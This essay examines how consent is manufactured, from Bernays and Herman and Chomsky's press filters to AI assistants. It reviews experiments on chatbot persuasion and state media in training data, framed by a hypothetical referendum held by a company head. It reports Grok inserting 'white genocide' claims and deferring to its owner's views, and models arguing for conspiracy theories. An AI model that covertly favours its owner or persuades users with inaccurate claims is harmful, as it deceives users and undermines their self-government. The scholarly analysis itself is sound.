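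Edward Bernays, who helped found the public relations business, sold the manufacture of consent as a service. In 1929, while working for the American Tobacco Company, he arranged for young women to smoke in New York's Easter parade as a protest for women's equality. His 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent" explained how to study an audience, choose themes and stage newsworthy events. He called this engineering "the very essence of the democratic process", since everyone in a democracy is free to persuade. That defence is weaker for the parade protest than for an open advertisement, because newspaper readers didn't know that a cigarette company had arranged the protest. Much of the evidence that his campaigns worked comes from Bernays, who was selling them.

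### Herman and Chomsky's five filters

The economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) from Lippmann. They argued that the American press usually supports the views of government and big business even though no censor tells it to. Editors can be sincere, they said, because five filters determine which stories and editors get through.

The first is ownership. Herman and Chomsky listed the 24 largest American media companies and showed that they were big profit-seeking businesses with close ties to banks and other corporations. General Electric, which bought the television network NBC in 1986, also made weapons components and nuclear reactors.

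Advertising is the second, because a paper that depends on advertising needs readers whom advertisers want to reach. Their main example was the *Daily Herald*, a British newspaper with a working-class readership. It closed in 1964 with 4.7 million readers, almost twice as many as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* combined.

Third, reporters need a steady supply of stories, and governments and companies provide it free. The US Air Force disclosed that its publicity work around 1980 included 140 newspapers and 615,000 press releases to service members' home-town papers. Official sources also save reporters work, since a paper can quote a general without investigating what he says.

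Herman and Chomsky called the fourth filter "flak", meaning complaints, lawsuits and threats of legislation that make a story expensive to run. Wealthy organizations can produce more of it than anyone else. The fifth was anticommunism, a shared belief that made accusations against communist states easy to accept and put critics of American policy on the defensive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Herman suggested that faith in markets had replaced anticommunism.

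For evidence, Herman and Chomsky compared coverage of similar events. In 1984 Polish secret policemen murdered a priest, Jerzy Popiełuszko. The *New York Times* ran 78 articles about him, and 57 about a hundred priests, nuns and other church workers murdered in Latin American countries within the American sphere of influence. Herman and Chomsky also compared coverage of elections. American reporters treated long queues of voters in El Salvador in 1982 as a sign of public support for the election, although voting was compulsory and government forces were killing opponents. When Nicaragua's left-wing government held an election in 1984, reporters concentrated on the pressure it put on the opposition.

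Critics reply that a communist state putting its own secret policemen on trial was unusual news. The media scholar Daniel Hallin argued that the model neglects journalists' professional standards, and that coverage of Vietnam became more critical once politicians in Washington disagreed about the war. For consent theory, the model's biggest gap is that its five filters explain what the press prints but not how it affects readers, as Herman later acknowledged. In a 1978 poll, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the Vietnam War was fundamentally wrong and immoral, a view that Herman and Chomsky thought the major papers had almost entirely excluded.

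### Measuring the effect on audiences

Because people choose which news they follow, it is hard to measure how the news affects them. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) addressed this problem by comparing German districts with good and bad radio reception, which depended largely on terrain and the position of transmitters. From 1929 the Weimar Republic's governments broadcast political news that favoured them, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the radio. In the election five weeks later, the Nazis did better where reception was good. Their national vote rose from 33.1% to 43.9%, but stormtroopers were also attacking and arresting opponents, so radio explains only part of the increase.

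Later antisemitic broadcasts encouraged people to denounce Jews in places where antisemitism had long been strong, but discouraged them from doing so where it had been weak.

Three of the same economists, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. Only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. They estimated that access to NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001. An effect that size would nearly account for the company head's majority in the referendum case, which he won with ten points to spare.

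*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, where the government already controlled the news. The researchers randomly assigned students either to use the internet as usual or to receive free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of the students with the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. For four months, the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly through quizzes with small cash prizes. These students kept reading it after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those new to it later paid for access themselves.

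Reading foreign news changed their opinions. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that these students' trust in the government was 21.3% lower. They also rated its economic and political performance more than a point lower on a ten-point scale. Across all of Chen and Yang's measures, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a real but modest change for 18 months.

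The lack of interest in foreign news may matter more for AI. Chen and Yang think students ignored it mainly because they underestimated its value, not because they feared punishment. If so, rival AI assistants would do little for voters who see no reason to doubt the one they already use. The experiment also gives some hope, since a few months of small prizes created a lasting habit of reading foreign news.

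### Rulers who rely on popularity

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many modern dictators survive by convincing citizens that they are competent, whereas earlier ones relied on terror. They found that, among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s.

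In their model, a small educated elite can see whether the ruler is competent. Everyone else judges from living standards and from what they hear, and will revolt if they conclude that he is incompetent. An incompetent ruler can censor the elite, buy its silence or broadcast excuses, but each of these takes money that could have raised living standards. The strategy works only while the elite is small enough to silence and the state can dominate the media. When it works, citizens reach a false conclusion even though they reason sensibly from what they have heard.

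Guriev and Treisman tested this on Gallup polls from more than 120 countries. Where the press was free, graduates and other people agreed about how free it was. As press freedom fell, graduates became more aware of censorship than other people, by up to almost 8 percentage points. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than other people did in authoritarian states, but more in established democracies. Guriev and Treisman infer that graduates know more about their rulers' failings. Graduates may also have different values. General discontent can't explain their lower approval in authoritarian states, because graduates there were more satisfied with their own lives than other people were.

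They accept that some of these rulers have been genuinely popular, including Vladimir Putin in Russia and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. They add that a ruler with an inflated reputation can use elections to "distill popularity into legitimacy". The company's head is trying to do the same with his referendum. Such a ruler might fail Greene and Cozzaglio's standard, because citizens who value competence are mistaken about whether he has it.

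A weakness of the method is that a government cannot easily hide a recession from people who have lost their jobs. Kremlin spokesmen have therefore tended to blame foreigners for bad economic news. They have to give the whole country the same excuse, whereas an AI assistant could give each unemployed person an explanation suited to their trade and town.

### Who owns the assistant

Herman and Chomsky's filters also apply when citizens get their news through an AI assistant or a social media feed. Ownership matters more there than it did in newspapers, because a newspaper owner has to work through editors, who can resign or tell a rival paper, while a few engineers can change all of an assistant's answers at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized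 change to Grok's instructions.

An AI model may favor its owner's views even if the owner never asks for this. In July 2025, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had inferred that its answers should match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions. Investigators who looked only for an order from the company's head would miss this kind of bias.

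Owners of social networks control the order in which posts appear. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some of these users had a feed that showed the newest posts first. They saw more political content and spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes barely changed. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its normal ranking during the study to limit misinformation, which may have hidden some of the algorithm's usual effect.

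Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered users' feeds on X, so they didn't need the company's permission. Over ten days of the 2024 campaign, they increased the number of hostile partisan posts shown to some of 1,256 users and reduced it for others. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, found an effect on political opinions too. In 2023 they paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Those who switched away from it did not shift in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists,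 whom they kept following after they turned it off. If they are right, barring an AI assistant from discussing a referendum before a second vote would leave some of its earlier influence in place.

Most of these effects are small, and none of the experiments tested an owner ranking posts for years to win support for himself. Conversation with a chatbot may change minds more than a feed does, and researchers have tested that separately.

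### Who pays, and who can punish

A company that relied on advertising to fund its AI assistant would have the same reasons as a newspaper to avoid offending advertisers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in 2026 and says they don't affect the chatbot's answers.

Governments can also influence media and AI companies as customers. Guriev and Treisman describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened critical radio stations by withholding state advertising until its allies could take them over. An executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires American agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A government may reasonably want accurate software, but its officials judge which answers are neutral, and a company that sells the same model to the state and the public has a reason to give the public answers those officials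 would accept.

Governments can punish AI companies through law or through flak. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so companies must follow the state's creed to do business there. In the United States, Missouri's attorney general threatened four technology companies in July 2025 because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The threat had weak legal grounds, but answering it still costs money, and a company can avoid another by having its chatbot decline such questions.

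### Which sources it learned from

A government can influence an AI assistant without owning, paying or threatening anyone, because models learn from text on the internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this in six studies, five of them about China. They first searched the Chinese-language part of a large public training dataset for passages that overlapped with news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so filtering out official websites would have missed most of them.

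Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their training data included those phrases. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 2, further on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news had a weaker effect. The original model described China as an autocracy, while the version trained on the most scripted news described it as a democracy.

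They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free.

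The comparison between countries is a correlation, and Chinese-language writing might be friendlier to China even without state control. The training experiment partly addresses this, since scripted news had the strongest effect. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the way they train their models. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, but argue that governments now have a reason to seek it.

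American companies don't officially offer these assistants in mainland China, so the readers most exposed to Beijing's version may be Chinese speakers elsewhere. Extra training on mainland news, which is written in simplified characters, also affected answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. The multi-country study is better evidence of a ruler's influence on his own subjects. A Vietnamese citizen who asks an American assistant about her government may get an answer shaped by that government's newspapers, and she has less reason to distrust the assistant's answer than the newspapers.

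Smaller languages are especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data available in Uyghur, the language of a persecuted minority in China. It also finds that an AI assistant that looks up state media while answering can give different answers to the same question in different languages.

Developers can filter their training data, but they must decide which sources to exclude. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, describes filtering out Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view. That reason is based on how the text was produced rather than on dislike of its opinions, so the filter is defensible by Rossi's standard. A government could give the same reason for removing its opponents' writing, and users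 would need to see the data to tell the two cases apart.

### Benn and Lazar on the crisis of legitimacy

Most measured effects are small, but Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think the practice threatens legitimacy even though it usually has little effect on any one person. By Automated Influence they mean the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions that change their behaviour. Such an intervention may be unlikely to move any particular voter, yet reliably move a group by a few points, which they call stochastic manipulation. This gives a few people power over the whole population, even though each voter has only a slight complaint.

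Attempts to influence people can do harm even when they fail, if people believe they work. Benn and Lazar compare this to suspecting that some of your neighbours are robots controlled by an enemy, which would make it hard to debate honestly with any of them. Only the companies know how well their methods work.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the companies' power lacks legitimacy. It grew out of private business, so its only claim to legitimacy is users' consent. But users agreed one at a time to exchange data that was worth little on its own, and nobody asked them as a group whether a few companies should have the power that the combined data created. Ordinarily the solution would be a public authority with power over the companies. Benn and Lazar think that giving governments this access to people's digital lives would be even worse, and they see no attractive solution.

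The argument about separate agreements applies well to a company whose power grew unnoticed. It is weaker against the company's head, who put a collective question to the public. Anyone objecting to him would have to show that his company influenced the answer.

### How to tell whether control produced the approval

In 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues tested whether Russians' approval of Putin was sincere by giving people a list of politicians and asking how many they supported, without asking which. Only some lists included Putin, so comparing the average totals showed his level of support without revealing who supported him. The estimate was about 80%, not far below the figure from direct questions. Fear therefore explained little of his popularity, but the method can't show whether control of television explained the rest.

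To show that a ruler's control of information increases approval, investigators need to compare people who received different information for reasons unrelated to their opinions, as happened with German radio reception. If approval is higher where the ruler's version of events reaches more people, that control probably produced some of it.

Another way to test this is to introduce outside information, as Chen and Yang did with students in Beijing. However, a drop in approval could mean that the foreign press had manipulated the students too. Approval can also rise, and Chen and Yang cite a study in which selected foreign articles about other countries made Chinese readers view China more favourably. Checkable facts provide stronger evidence. The students learned about real events that Chinese media had concealed, and if a belief weakens when people learn such facts, it depended on their not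 knowing them.

Investigators can also look at how approval responds to failure. For example, waiting lists might lengthen after the company's head takes over the hospitals, and his approval might fall among people who don't use the assistant but hold steady among those who do. That would suggest the assistant was keeping his approval up, but only if people had been randomly assigned to use it or not.

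Adena and colleagues could study the effects of Nazi radio because some districts couldn't receive it. An assistant that works everywhere leaves no such districts for comparison. A legislature could create a comparison by making a dominant company release major changes to its assistant in randomly chosen regions first, and by letting independent researchers survey people in all regions. It would need to pass that law well before any referendum, because by the time of the vote the assistant may have been answering questions in every region for ten years.

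## How far AI conversation changes political beliefs

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with an AI system about politics, though they cannot switch off a nationwide assistant in some districts. In a typical experiment, they ask people for their view of a policy, have some of them discuss it with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. The others form a control group and usually chat with a similar system about something unrelated to politics. People may answer differently the second time because they have had more time to think or want to please the researchers paying them. These influences affect both groups, so the difference between the groups measures the chatbot's effect.

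### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters.

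| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (later round) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A coaching tool showed them how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to be statistically reliable. No individual's estimated persuasive effect was as large as the AI's average.

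AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much people's views changed, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

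The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say, and hardly at all from special insight into the listener. This makes it harder to call the result persuasion, in the sense of offering reasons a person can examine and reject, because 37 claims in 14 minutes leave about 23 seconds to examine each one.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked with the canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The sum was small, and giving part of it to a children's charity is easier than changing one's vote.

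### True facts, false facts and no facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), an earlier experiment by much the same group, tested what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 conversations. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more than its own message did. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to someone's personal details made little difference. Packing in information helped most, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

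Given these results, a critic of the referendum should look for an instruction to load every answer with facts that favour the company's head. He wouldn't need psychological profiles of the voters, because the instruction would be more effective, and nobody reading a single answer would notice anything odd.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examined whether facts have to be true to persuade people, using conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. There was no control conversation, because earlier experiments had found that chatting with an AI about something else hardly changes belief in a conspiracy theory.

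GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version that the public used argued for the theories just as readily and about as effectively. The debunking conversations did produce more very large changes of mind. But people who had heard the case for a theory rated the AI as more informative and less adversarial than those who had heard the case against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

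Simple measures prevented or reversed much of the harm. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its effect in promoting the theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories. These results are encouraging where a company wants its assistant to be truthful. In the referendum case, though, the candidate decides whether the assistant must be accurate and whether anyone sends out corrections.

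A chatbot can change beliefs without being told to persuade. In experiments for *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that had no such instruction but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. Only the chatbot that couldn't use evidence did much worse. Yale researchers found a weaker effect of the same kind on opinions, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. People who asked a chatbot about historical events shifted modestly towards the slant of its answers, even though the answers were accurate and the chatbot had no instruction to persuade.

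### Candidates and telephone calls

Most of these experiments concern policies, and people's views of a politician they already like or dislike may be harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a December 2025 paper in *Nature*. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters.

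The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, at about ten points. They were also larger on a single policy, the legalization of psychedelic drugs, at 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, more than half the effect disappeared, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, who reviewed the *Nature* and *Science* papers together in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), judged AI to be "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

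If the company's head aimed to manipulate citizens, the smaller American figure is the more worrying one for him. Americans had spent nine years forming opinions of Trump before any chatbot spoke to them, and citizens would presumably also know the head of a company they use every day fairly well. The powers he is asking for would be new to them, though.

AI seems able to persuade people by speech as well as by text, at least to some degree. *The sound of persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents telephoned about 4,300 Americans and argued with them about government spending. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an account of the study in the Russian newspaper Век, the calls lasted two or three minutes, and GPT-4o asked for the person's opinion on defence or on aid to the poor and then argued for the opposite one. The researchers mainly wanted to know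 whether a male voice would be more persuasive than a female one, and it wasn't. On average, people moved towards the AI's side, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor.

### How quickly the effects fade

The effects fade as people forget the arguments and meet other ones. In the *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the *Nature* study, about a third remained after several weeks. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which asked participants the same questions again five to ten months after their conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect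 on a second donation four and a half months later.

Some of the effect remains, which is evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the rest fades, a ruler who needs continuing approval would have to keep renewing it. The fading is much less of a problem for someone who needs to win only one vote, since they can reach people in the last few days and stay in office long after those people have changed their minds back.

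### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All the experiments so far had people sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three conditions. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot. The rest used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

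Eight weeks of subtle persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

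He does not dispute that the experiments measure something real. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. His own open conversation also had a large effect, but it is hard to get people to have one.

In the referendum case, half the voters raised the question with the assistant themselves, and presumably talked about it for more than a sentence or two. They are more like the people in the open conversation than like those who had an argument slipped into a chat about something else, although they weren't expecting their assistant to campaign. The company's head needed to win over at least one in five of them, and a 21-point shift is just about enough.

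But he would need nearly every condition to favor him. If the effect faded as it did in the *Science* experiment, a conversation a month before the vote would have an effect of about 8 points on polling day, and one ten months before would have an effect of about 3. Effects on candidates are also usually smaller than effects on policies, and this vote is about a man as well as a constitutional change. Based on the experiments, it is possible but unlikely that conversations during the campaign alone produced the whole ten-point margin. For a 52% result, he would have needed to win over only one user in twenty-five, which is well within what researchers have measured.

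### Why elections show so little

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found hardly any sign that AI had changed the results of the American midterm elections in November 2026, which is surprising if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it Republican money, yet polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. One of them reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied kept going for an hour or more. None of the five foreign influence operations using ChatGPT in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

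Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easier, since participants have volunteered their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but not revolutionary. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

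The evidence about reach is convincing, but the election results are weaker evidence than they look. If AI texts were as persuasive as Kalla's open conversation and 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, the campaign would gain about a third of a percentage point among all the voters it targeted. That gain would be undetectable in results where the polls were off by four points for other reasons. The advertisements provide little evidence about conversation, because viewers can't argue with them.

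In the midterms, campaigns were also strangers trying to interrupt people. When someone opens an assistant to ask a question, it already has the attention that the campaigns couldn't buy. Tadepalli says he leaves out other cases, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, where the evidence on social media feeds is more relevant than any of these results. So the failure of campaign chatbots is a good reason to expect little from the next one, but it shouldn't reassure us much about an assistant that half the country consults.

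### Mercier's case that people are not gullible

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people worry far too much about persuasion of every kind. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues from evolution that humans can't be easy to fool. If believing others had regularly harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have collapsed. In his account, people compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and weigh any reasons the speaker gives. When these checks give no clear answer, people tend to keep the opinion they had.

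Mercier uses this to explain why so much propaganda fails, as Nazi radio did where antisemitism had been weak. Advertising and election campaigns usually have tiny effects. People also hold many false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans told pollsters that a Washington pizzeria might be hiding a child abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle, but most believers did nothing. In 2023, Mercier, Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears of AI misinformation were overblown, partly because anyone who wants misinformation can already find more than enough.

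The AI experiments fit parts of Mercier's account very well. Most of the persuasion comes from facts and arguments, as expected if people weigh reasons. Clever targeting adds little, and views drift back towards where they started. But the checks Mercier describes are meant to catch falsehoods, and they did badly at this in the experiments. Costello and colleagues set out the same optimistic reasoning, that true claims should persuade more because they have better evidence, but found no consistent advantage for truth when the AI could lie. Hackenburg's participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

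Mercier could answer that the participants had little reason to be on their guard. They were discussing subjects that most people know only slightly, with a partner that had no visible interest in the result, and little depended on being right. That seems a fair reply, but it shows where his argument is weakest when applied to the referendum. His best examples of failed persuasion involve governments, parties and advertisers, whose motives audiences knew. Someone whose assistant has served her well for ten years has good reason to trust it, so she can be properly vigilant and still be persuaded by its owner's case.

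### Measured effects and forecasts

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change minds more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in an October 2023 post, which Tadepalli quotes, that AI would reach it "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Hackenburg's results meet this definition for text conversations between strangers about policy. But people can resist the AI, as 52 per cent of those who began by opposing its position still didn't support it afterwards.

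Three further views are often held together, and the evidence for each is different. One is that stronger systems will persuade much better. The earlier experiments found that larger models had some advantage, though training and instructions mattered more. Hackenburg's data also suggest diminishing returns. The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims the AI made, so going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, and adding another 4 the same way would take well over a hundred claims. In a 14-minute conversation, that is one every seven or eight seconds. A stronger system would have to pick better claims instead of making more of them, and nobody knows how much more persuasive that could make it.

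Another possibility is that a ruler with a monopoly on information would change beliefs far more than a chatbot does in an experiment. Nobody has tested this, and the experimental results can't easily be extended to it. Participants went home to newspapers, friends and rival assistants, which may be why the effects faded. Costello's team also corrected the falsehoods before people left. A ruler who controlled most of what people read could leave out the corrections and repeat the argument whenever its effect began to fade. Studies of censorship and broadcasting suggest that such control matters, but they measured old media and mostly found effects of a few points.

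The last claim is that small influences add up over years. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the Yale study, says its modest effects "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. Kalla's result is the only one here that lasted longer than a conversation or two, but it doesn't show whether the effect would keep growing. If a one-point effect in eight weeks kept growing in a straight line, it would pass six points in a year. If it levelled off or faded like the others, it would never get much above one point. An experiment with 3,160 people is also too small to distinguish a one-point change in votes from no change.

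### The experiment that would settle it

A better test would follow people for two years or more while they used an assistant they had chosen. Researchers would randomly give some of them a version that favoured its owner whenever the owner came up, and would also vary whether a rival assistant was just as easy to use. Participants would agree beforehand to join a study of biased advice, but would not know which version they had. Each group would need about 40,000 people to reliably detect a one-point difference in votes.

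No one should run this experiment on a national election. A large cooperative or pension fund could run it on a members' vote about renewing its contract with the company that makes the assistant, provided that members voted again after learning who had received which version. If the leaning assistant gained the company one point after eight weeks and the gain was still one point after two years, Kalla would be right that the danger is small, at least from quiet influence. If the gain kept growing, and grew fastest among people who could not easily consult a competing source, the ten years of slow influence in the referendum case would deserve more attention than anything the assistant said during the campaign. Only an AI company could supply 40,000 users for each group, so an independent body would have to choose the questions and hold the data.

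## Whether power can shape what people want

Such an experiment would show how an assistant affects votes, but using one for ten years might also change what people want from a government. Long before AI, social scientists were arguing about whether the powerful can shape what people want. The best-known argument that they can is in a short 1974 book by the British theorist Steven Lukes, which he reprinted with replies to his critics in *Power* (Lukes, 2005).

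### Smoke over Gary

Lukes divides power into three dimensions. His main example is air pollution in Gary, Indiana, which the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared with neighbouring East Chicago in a 1971 book. The two steel cities were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962.

The first dimension is winning open disputes. The political scientist Robert Dahl measured it in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose proposals passed and whose failed in decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed on different subjects, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. This method would have found very little in Gary, because for years the city made no decision about air pollution. U.S. Steel, which had built the city, rarely joined the debate even after it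 began.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power can also keep matters off the agenda, which Lukes counts as the second dimension. In Gary, U.S. Steel's reputation was enough to keep pollution off the agenda. One campaigner, who wished there had been a fight, recalled that the company's executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power.

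Bachrach and Baratz assumed that this kind of power is at work only if somebody has a grievance, even a private one. Lukes disagrees. His third dimension of power is shaping what people want so that no grievance arises, which he calls the "supreme exercise of power." In Gary, this would mean residents seeing the smoke as a sign of good wages and not wanting it gone. Crenson thought that a city's institutions could influence what its people chose to care about. But much of his evidence came from political leaders, so it is better evidence of what was on the agenda than of what residents wanted.

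### Hegemony and false consciousness

Lukes drew on Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote his *Prison Notebooks* in Mussolini's jails. Gramsci wanted to know why workers in Western countries put up with capitalism. He thought the ruling class led workers as well as coercing them, and he called this leadership hegemony. Scholars disagree about how it works. On one reading, the ruling class's ideas spread through schools, churches and newspapers until they seem like common sense. On another, which the political scientist Adam Przeworski defends, employers keep workers' consent by giving them a real share of the gains, and lose it if that share shrinks too far. This kind of bargain need not change what anybody wants.

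Friedrich Engels was the first to write of "false consciousness", in a private letter to the historian Franz Mehring, according to U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *False Consciousness* (2017). He meant that thinkers do not know the real motives behind their own ideas. Later Marxists usually meant that workers believe the system serves them when it harms them. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* reconstructs Marx's idea similarly. On this reading, ideological beliefs are false in a way that works against the interests of the people who hold them. Those people may be mistaken about what is good for them or how to get it.

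Deception, by contrast, leaves the victim's aims unchanged, so she can correct her mistake by learning the facts. Suppose U.S. Steel had hidden measurements showing that the smoke caused disease. Residents who cared about their health would have had a reason to act once they saw the figures. But someone who had grown up believing that decent families don't complain about the mill might have seen the same figures and done nothing. No one would have had to lie to her, and the mill's managers may have shared her belief.

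### The missing comparison

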